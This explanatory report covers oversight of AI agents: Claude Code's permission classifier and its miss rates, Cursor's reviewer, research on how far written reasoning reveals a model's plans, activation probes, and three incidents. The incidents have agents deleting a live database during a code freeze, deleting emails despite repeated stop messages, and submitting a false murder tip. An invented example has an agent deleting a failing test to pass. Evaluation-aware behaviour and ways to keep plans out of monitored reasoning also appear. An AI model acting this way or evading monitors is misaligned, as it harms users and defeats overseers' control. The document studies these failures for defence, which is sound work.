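The classifier reads less than the agent does. The table applies the launch design to the branch example, with some details invented.

| Text in the agent's context | Does the classifier read it? |
|---|---|
| The user's request to clean up old branches | Yes |
| The agent's reasoning that nobody needs these branches | No |
| The command that lists the remote branches | Yes |
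| The list of branches that comes back | No |
| The command that deletes the selected branches | Yes |

Anthropic left the agent's reasoning out of the classifier's input because a wrong but convincing claim from the agent, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier", could affect the classifier's decision. It also left out tool results because they can carry prompt injections. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

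In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested, because its input didn't include the requests.

If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up, because it doesn't see tool results. It also can't check who owns the job if that information appeared only in a tool result.

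The classifier also doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning being honest, so it can block a harmful command even if the agent hides its motive. Catching a harmless-looking command with a bad purpose would require checking the reasoning instead.

### What 52 cases can settle

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use. The second contained real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained artificial attempts to send private data outside. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

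| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| 52 real overeager actions | Action missed | 6.6% (3 or 4) | 17% (about 9) |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Action missed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the number of false alarms and raise the number of misses. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common overeager actions are. If they made up one in every thousand calls, then over 10,000 calls the second stage would avoid about 810 wrong blocks and let through about one more overeager action. If they made up one in a hundred, it would let through about ten more.

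Anthropic's figures don't include that frequency, and they give only a rough idea of the miss rate. The classifier missed 9 of 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Each case changes the rate by almost two percentage points, so the set is too small to show whether a small change to the classifier has helped.

Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often.

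### Consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program). The agent took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

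A model can usually tell from a command that it will delete something, but to judge whether the user consented, it has to work out what the user meant, which may not be clear from the request. Two outside tests focused on such requests, using 128 tasks in which an agent had to cancel jobs, restart services or delete files and branches. Many of the requests were deliberately vague about which ones the user meant.

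In the first of these tests, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that auto mode let through 81% of all unsafe actions and 70% of the unsafe actions that the classifier reviewed. They warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks in the autumn with newer models and two other products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. In two later rounds with the same 24 actions, it missed 10 and then 16, which shows how much a result from a few dozen cases can vary.

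Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, the answer key might let the agent delete only the user's own files even though the request didn't mention ownership. The researchers then added a sentence stating which part of the system, whose property and which component the agent could touch. Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

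The added sentence helped the agents as well as the checkers. In 384 new runs that included it, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the right state rose from 25% to 94%. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, but users writing their own would often leave something out.

A stronger checking model didn't reliably reduce misses, and neither did giving the checker tool results without explicit rules. Tool results did help once the rules were explicit, cutting misses from 9% to 2% in a common test procedure with several models. Anthropic therefore gives up some accuracy by withholding tool results to protect against injected text.

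Codex's checker made a different mistake. Even when the scope was stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. Most of its explanations mentioned that the effect was small or reversible, but a user may not want an action even if it does limited damage.

Under Anthropic's current rules, consent must be specific. According to Anthropic, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Under the classifier's instructions, no consent can authorise some actions, such as sending private data outside.

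### Subagents and repeated blocks

A subagent receives the lead agent's brief instead of the user's request. A classifier that checked only the subagent's actions would therefore treat everything in the brief as authorised. To prevent this, the classifier checks the brief before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and it can block the handoff.

The subagent's actions go through the same checks as the lead agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, because a web page or file may have misled the subagent while it worked. At this point the classifier can only attach a warning to the subagent's report. The lead agent still receives the report and decides what to do with it.

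After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for permission again. If all the calls were harmless and 0.4% of them were blocked, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls. If a session gets there sooner, the likely cause is that the agent is overreaching or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

This return to a person works only if someone is there. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now continues with the rest of the job.

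### Changes by November 2026

Auto mode became the default for many individual and team accounts in August, and most interactive sessions on all plans now start in it. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5. Its input also includes the project's standing instructions and, when a command could discard unsaved work, a note from the harness on whether there is any.

Some rules have loosened. In March, the list of things to block included pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. The current default allows these pushes, although the classifier still checks their content.

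The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review". It rereads the conversation before each decision to find these limits, so a limit can be lost if context compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on consent. When a request could mean either local or remote branches, asking the user is the surest way to find out which, whereas the classifier's decision would be a guess.

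### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, a rival programming tool, has a similar system and reports different figures. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a small model that reviews actions not already covered by a list of permitted commands or by a sandbox. Before deciding, the reviewer can open files in the project, including a script the agent is trying to run. Anthropic's classifier can't open files, but it also reads less text that an attacker might have written.

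Cursor's Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. The 4% includes correct blocks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only harmless actions that the classifier blocked.

Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own developers' work, and added invented cases of serious harm because real ones were too rare. It also ran the same case several times and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the instructions were unclear. Gomes and McPeak show that Auto-review rarely interrupts people, but they don't report how often it allows actions it should block.

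### How supervision changes with experience

Users were already moving away from approving every action before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. In this study, automatic approval means the agent ran without any manual approval, not that a classifier checked its actions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

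| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

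The agent also stopped by itself to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it, but the main text of the study gives no ratio for this second comparison.

The table shows the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as a Claude model classified them.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
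|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

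The common reasons for interrupting the agent do not include stopping a harmful action, though some of the corrections may have done that. The rise in interruptions is therefore evidence that experienced users follow the work, but not that they stop damage in time. Similarly, the study counted the agent's questions but did not judge whether it asked them at the right moments.

### One script, many calls

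The checks described so far rely on the agent making one tool call at a time. But the agent can also write a script that makes many calls and passes the results from one to the next. Cloudflare explains that this saves space in the context because the script can filter the results and return only what the model needs.

For the branch example, an agent might write this:

```
for branch in list_remote_branches():
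    if branch.days_since_last_change > 90:
        delete_branch(branch)
```

With separate calls, the agent would first get the list and then propose a deletion naming specific branches, where the reviewer might notice a colleague's branch. Here the reviewer has to approve the deletions before anyone knows which branches are older than 90 days.

Docker warns developers that its version of this feature prompts for approval once for the whole script instead of once per call. It advises them to treat that approval as covering everything the script's tools could do. In Claude Code, when the equivalent feature is on, the classifier reviews the code once before it runs and doesn't review the calls inside it. A developer who wants a check on each deletion can keep the deletion tool out of scripts, so that the agent has to call it separately after the list comes back.

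### Approving each action or being able to step in

Anthropic concludes from its February study that good oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as the person can intervene when it matters. It argues that rules requiring approval for each action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. The tester study supports the point about safety, since requiring people to approve everything would have stopped only about one in seven of the dangerous commands.

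Intervening helps only if somebody notices a problem before the damage happens. The longest turns in the study lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch an agent for that long. A command that deletes remote branches may take only a second. Intervention works best when a job goes wrong gradually, such as a misguided rewrite of a program, because the user can stop it and restore the earlier version. If an action is irreversible, a person or an automated check has to decide whether to allow it before it runs.

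Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, and its evidence for auto mode's safety comes mostly from studies it ran or paid for. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A person who reads an approval prompt carefully also has one advantage over any classifier, because they know what they meant by the request.

The two methods can be combined. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, let low-risk actions proceed, ask about risky ones and make mistakes easy to undo. It also suggests further research on whether developers who watch an agent's output read approval requests less closely.

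If people had to approve only irreversible actions, they would see few prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible, although a model made that estimate from individual tool calls. Claude Code already supports something close to this, because rules that require a prompt still apply in auto mode. A team can let the classifier handle routine commands and require a person to approve every release to customers.

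## Tests of how much the written reasoning reveals

Claude Code's classifier ignores the agent's reasoning by design. Many other monitors rely on that reasoning, and they can catch a bad plan before a tool call only if the plan appears in the text. During 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how well models can keep their plans out of their written reasoning. OpenAI called its March results reassuring. In November and December, both organisations reported that models were becoming harder to monitor.

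### How to score a monitor

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what an agent is doing from the available evidence, including the agent's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the observer should be able to tell whether the agent is working as intended.

Reasoning can be unfaithful and still contain the information a monitor needs. Suppose an agent's reasoning omits a hint that influenced the agent but states plainly that it is about to delete a colleague's files. The reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor checking for deletions could still use it to detect this one.

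In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's researchers had a second model read an agent's reasoning and decide whether the agent had misbehaved. They scored the result as follows:

g-mean² = share of bad runs flagged × share of good runs passed

The score multiplies the share of bad runs a monitor flags by the share of good runs it passes, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. If 20 of 100 runs are bad, a monitor that flags 16 of them and passes 72 of the 80 good runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every run passes none of the good ones, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

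OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly. The paper describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, but warns that changes in training could remove the advantage.

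Direct tests like these need many reliably labelled examples of misbehaviour, which are hard to get. Researchers therefore also use two indirect measures. One is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The other is how well a model can control what its reasoning says when told to, which OpenAI calls controllability.

### Two ways to keep a plan out of the text

In an invented example, a programming agent has to repair a shop's refund code so that a failing test passes. The harness holds each tool call until a monitor has read the reasoning before it. The agent proposes this call:

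```
delete_lines
{"file": "tests/test_refunds.py", "from": 40, "to": 58}
```

The call removes the failing test and leaves the refund code broken. Which of these texts the monitor reads may affect whether it detects this.

| How the model reached the decision | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| It worked out the shortcut in writing | "The refund code is hard to fix. If I delete this test, the run will pass." |
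| It worked out the shortcut without writing | "Now I'll update the test file." |
| It reasoned in writing but kept the shortcut out | "This test covers the old refund rules, so it can go." |

The first stand-in concerns the second row. Deleting a test takes little thought, so many models could decide to do it without writing anything. A harder plan, such as also changing the test report so that nobody notices, would leave traces in the reasoning of any model that couldn't work it out without writing. The second stand-in concerns the third row, where the model has to write to think but chooses its words. Both measure what a model can do, and a model with either ability may never use it to hide anything.

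Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that leading models can do tasks that take a person about three minutes without writing out their reasoning. That might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. The researchers call the estimate a lower bound. Forcing a reasoning model to answer briefly may make it perform unusually badly, and a model could also learn to encode its reasoning in harmless-looking text.

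### The reassuring result in March

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a test of whether models can follow instructions about how they reason. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from one of five existing test sets with one such instruction. The problems include science questions, function calls and software repairs. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain words central to the problem, or add a given word to the end of every sentence. A model's score is the share of its reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

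Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested how well 13 reasoning models could control their chains of thought, and the leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models understood the instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking one, then kept breaking it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, the researchers' own summary of the study, adds that models find it easier to control their final output.

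Larger models had somewhat more control, although the gain levelled off. Longer reasoning reduced control. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also reduced it in a small model, whose score fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also helped, but mostly on the kinds of instruction used in the search.

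OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. The score of 15.4% is more reassuring about long schemes than about a single bad tool call, because a long scheme would require the model to succeed repeatedly. If a model could leave out an incriminating thought 15.4% of the time, independently at each step, it would succeed at three steps in a row only 0.4% of the time.

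Following the instructions is also only a rough substitute for concealment. A model that can't keep to lowercase letters for several pages might still be able to leave out one sentence. OpenAI acknowledges that its test could overestimate or underestimate a model's control over its written reasoning. It says an ideal test would use models that pursue harmful goals of their own and have a reason to evade a monitor.

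A little training can raise the scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in April that fine-tuning models to follow instructions about their reasoning raised their control on OpenAI's test by an average of 5.9%. The training instructions came from a different test, but one closely resembled an instruction in OpenAI's. Without that one, the gain was 5.0%. METR wrote that the effect on agents, which reason over many rounds, was unclear.

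OpenAI's researchers didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay that way. They called the evaluation an early warning and promised to publish scores with future models. They also repeated a commitment not to train directly on what the reasoning says. If a company penalises a model for writing that it will delete a test, the model may learn to delete it without saying so.

### What makes models harder to read

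In November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* how pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on model-written text affect the two stand-ins.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

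Here p is the probability the model gave to the token xᵢ that came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of ⅛ has a perplexity of 8. If it raises the probability to ⅙, its perplexity falls to 6.

The OpenAI researchers found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing out the steps. One plausible reason is that people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may print the result of a calculation without the working, and a model must do some of that working internally to predict the result.

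The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and less monitorable reasoning. Lower perplexity may not be the cause, since companies change many things from one model to the next. But lower perplexity generally makes a model more capable, so companies are unlikely to give it up to keep the reasoning readable.

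Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. draganover cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a model that passes its data through the same layers several times. Such a model can do more computation steps between written tokens, and a monitor can't read those steps.

Wang, Low and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and model-written training text can both increase the other stand-in, a model's control over its reasoning. In March, by contrast, reinforcement learning had sharply reduced control in the small mathematics model. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage a model to follow instructions about its style of reasoning, while broader training might teach it to follow instructions everywhere. That explanation is a guess, but the conflict means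 that the March result for one small model is weak evidence that further training will keep control low.

Wang, Low and colleagues call both stand-ins imperfect, but conclude that the results together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Within eight months, OpenAI had moved from calling the situation reassuring to expecting it to get worse. The two conclusions don't contradict each other, because the March one covered only control over reasoning in the models of the time.

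### AISI's results in December

AISI had warned of such a decline in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might erode. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), used results from AISI's own pre-release tests of models. It reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

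The biggest jump was in unwritten reasoning. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student an estimated 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A competition problem gives the solver everything it needs, whereas an agent has to find things out, and its tool calls show what it is looking for. Still, few single decisions in an agent's job would take a strong student 40 minutes. A model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could decide to delete a test, and work out a respectable reason for doing so, before it wrote anything. The 40-minute figure can't be compared with Redwood Research's three minutes to measure progress, because the two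 groups used different problems.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This fits OpenAI's finding in March that models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use without being told to. In a separate test, monitors saw only the models' actions, and recent models got past them more often than earlier ones had.

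Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain-of-thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Test scores may therefore not apply to ordinary work, though it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low.

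The companies' own direct tests show the same decline as the indirect measures. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported the same of Astra.

### What a monitor can still learn

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In the refund example, a monitor would be more likely to catch an agent that planned to rewrite the test report, forge a log entry and mislead a reviewer than one that only deleted a test.

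*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, a news report in The Next Web on AISI's tests, says that the models often left the cheating out of their reasoning. In some runs, though, a model considered in its reasoning whether a step counted as cheating and then took it. A monitor that read the reasoning could have stopped those runs before the step.

A confession in the reasoning is therefore as useful as ever, but the absence of one now means less. Suppose that one run in a hundred is bad and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of bad runs, the chance that a run it passes is bad is

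0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

If reading the reasoning catches only 40% of bad runs, a run that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being bad. That is still lower than the original 1%, but three times the chance in the previous case.

Other kinds of monitoring can partly replace reading an agent's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists ordinary security and network monitoring alongside models that review an agent's actions and reasoning. Security and network monitoring can catch a connection to a forbidden server regardless of what the agent writes in its reasoning, but like Claude Code's classifier, it can miss a permitted action taken for a bad purpose. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning, and it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

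*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report on the model, is more pessimistic. It argues that within a year OpenAI will very probably no longer be able to rely on reading the reasoning as it does now, and that it has no promising backup. AISI's evidence about long reasoning gives some reason to doubt that the failure will be so complete, but a forecast based on the jump from 6 minutes to 40 can't be dismissed.

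### What people outside the companies can read

Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models see at most a summary of the reasoning that these monitors read, and the summary can omit a plan that the reasoning states. For example, "If I delete this test, the run will pass" might become "Considering how to get the tests to pass". A user who sees only the summary can't tell whether the model kept its plan out of the reasoning or the summary omitted it.

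Companies have practical reasons to withhold the full text, such as keeping competitors from training on it. But for an employee who has to approve the agent's next tool call, a harmless summary is weaker evidence that the call is safe than harmless reasoning would be. The employee would learn more from the proposed change itself, which shows the 19 deleted lines.

Outsiders depend on the companies even for a general picture of how much written reasoning reveals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also worked on the November study. When Astra's release started a public argument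 over its hidden reasoning, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) noted that, under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this information to the EU's AI Office.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes chain-of-thought monitorability among twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use. It finds that the methods ready today work only if the company running the model cooperates. A government that relies on these methods therefore has to trust the company to some extent.

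To check part of what companies report, Redwood Research has proposed that outside evaluators publish roughly how much step-by-step computation each company's models can do without producing readable text. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the models' designs. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company's account was false. The reports would also cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

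### Probes that read the model before a tool call

Someone with access to a model's internals can also try to examine those instead of the text. A model produces each token by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through its layers. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from those numbers. Tatsat and Shater built two probes at the British bank Barclays (*Beyond the Black Box*, 2026). One predicts whether an agent's next step requires a tool, and the other whether the tool call will carry low, medium or high risk.

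The method works in four steps.

1. The software stops at a point where the agent is about to choose a step, and takes the activations for the last 32 tokens from several layers.
2. It averages them and passes them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time.
3. The probe multiplies each selected feature by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability.
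4. In the proposed system, the harness then allows the step, runs it in a sandbox, blocks it or sends it to a person.

For the first probe, the calculation is

p(tool needed) = σ(w · z + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where z contains the features, w the weights and b a constant. Suppose one feature is active when a request involves current prices and another when it mentions an account. If their values are 2 and 1, their weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −2, the total is 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Setting the price feature to zero brings the total to −1.5 and the probability to 18%, so a reviewer can see that the warning rested on that feature. Tatsat and Shater tested their probes in this way.

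Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on records of multi-step tool use and applied them to two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probe for whether a tool was needed gave the stronger and more stable signal on tasks held back from training. The risk probe helped once a tool call was warranted, but its results depended more on how the researchers divided the risk levels and which test they used. A simpler probe, which read the activations directly, was more accurate than one that used the features. The researchers kept the features because a reviewer can inspect them to trace a warning.

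The probe's most useful warning may be that the agent is about to skip a tool call it needs. A harness can already hold a risky call and check its arguments, but when the booking agent fails to look up the travel policy, there is no call to check. If the probe indicates that a tool is needed and the agent is about to answer without one, the harness could pause the agent.

The probes are much further from detecting a hidden motive. The risk levels came from keywords for types of action. Lookups mostly counted as low risk, while logging in and sending external messages counted as high. In the refund example, the risk probe might recognise that the agent is about to change a file, but it was not trained to tell an honest edit from a dishonest one. The label for whether a tool was needed came from the correct next action in the records, so the first probe learned what the task required rather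 than what the model intended.

The probe is also limited by its timing, because it reads the model before the model has written anything for the current step. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move typically settled only about halfway through its reasoning, so an early reading could miss the eventual decision. Switching off features showed which ones the probe relied on, but Tatsat and Shater left open whether those features also control what the model does.

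### Training the reasoning to be more informative

A company could also try to restore what the text reveals. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where R is the reasoning, Y the output and H entropy. If an agent is equally likely to delete a test or repair the code, the entropy is 1 bit. If a reader of its reasoning can predict the choice with 90% certainty, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits.

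The reward uses no monitor and no labels for bad behaviour, so the model isn't learning to pass the monitor that will later check it. The researchers tested the training on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less revealing. They had compressed one model's reasoning, trained another to get past a monitor, and fine-tuned the third on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning hadn't been made less revealing, the training also made unsafe responses easier to predict.

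The reward favours reasoning that predicts what the model will do, even if it doesn't give the real reason. For example, a model might write "This test covers the old refund rules, so it can go" before deleting a test. A monitor can use this to predict the deletion, but would have to check the refund rules to find out that the reason is false.

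## Three incidents in which agents went on when they should have stopped

The deleted test in the refund example was invented, but agents have gone past limits in real use. In July 2025 one deleted a company's live database, in early 2026 another deleted a researcher's email, and in July 2026 a third sent police a false tip about a murder. All three had instructions in writing about what not to do, and nothing outside the model stopped their actions before they took effect.

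### A database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he was "vibe coding" an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs for its users. Vibe coding means describing what you want and leaving the code to the agent. By the ninth day the agent was working on an app for a database of business contacts.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a freeze on code and actions. The agent made changes anyway and deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin found the loss when he returned to the project, according to *Cuando la IA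 borra tu base de datos*, and made it public on 18 July.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorisation and told him that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

The freeze was only a written instruction to leave the database alone, and the agent could still delete the database. In his post about the deletion, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin complained that Replit had already been "constantly ignoring code freezes".

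Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced safer rollbacks and separate development and live databases. An agent can work on the development copy, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores a freeze, provided the agent has no other way to change that data.

### An inbox too big for the context

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and other services. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from some accounts when she gave it another inbox to look at. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", as Willison quotes her.

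The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent then began deleting email.

Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes by hand. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had deleted more than 200 emails by then.

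The evidence for the deletion is better than the evidence for its cause. The compaction explanation comes from Yue, who doesn't regard it as complete. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She added that she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out.

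Losing the instruction would explain why the agent didn't wait, but not why it deleted anything. It may have been continuing the job it was already doing, if the summary kept the request to clear old email but dropped the exception for this inbox. This is a guess, and someone would have to read the summary to check it.

Oversight failed at two points. The instruction to wait was only text, so compaction could remove it. A harness rule that held every deletion for approval would have survived compaction. Yue's stop messages were also text, and it isn't clear whether the model read them between actions or the harness held them until the job ended. Either way, she needed a control on her phone that could end the run without relying on the model.

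### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites and systems in ways the company hadn't intended. In one case, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) says the model was instructed never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

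One of the pages, from the Philadelphia police, had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Unlike Replit's agent, this one didn't clearly break an instruction. The word "destructive" may have been meant to cover actions like deleting records, and a false witness statement does a different kind of harm. The model could have left the form unsent or chosen a harmless task on the page. There was no check on the form before it was submitted, the last point when anyone could have kept the tip from the police.

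The stopping point was clearer in another case from the report, in which a model should have stopped before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In other cases, Claude models went past restrictions on servers, data and web access. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, since nothing was blocking the model.

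### Seventy-two days in the log

Anthropic had a record of the tip from the start, but didn't find it for more than two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip at 11:27 pm | 0 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the results of a large search for more serious incidents | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | 72 |
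| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, by their account | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Anthropic gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because their system had marked it as spam and it never reached an investigator. The filter kept detectives from wasting time on a false lead, but it also meant that none of them had a chance to notice something odd and trace the tip.

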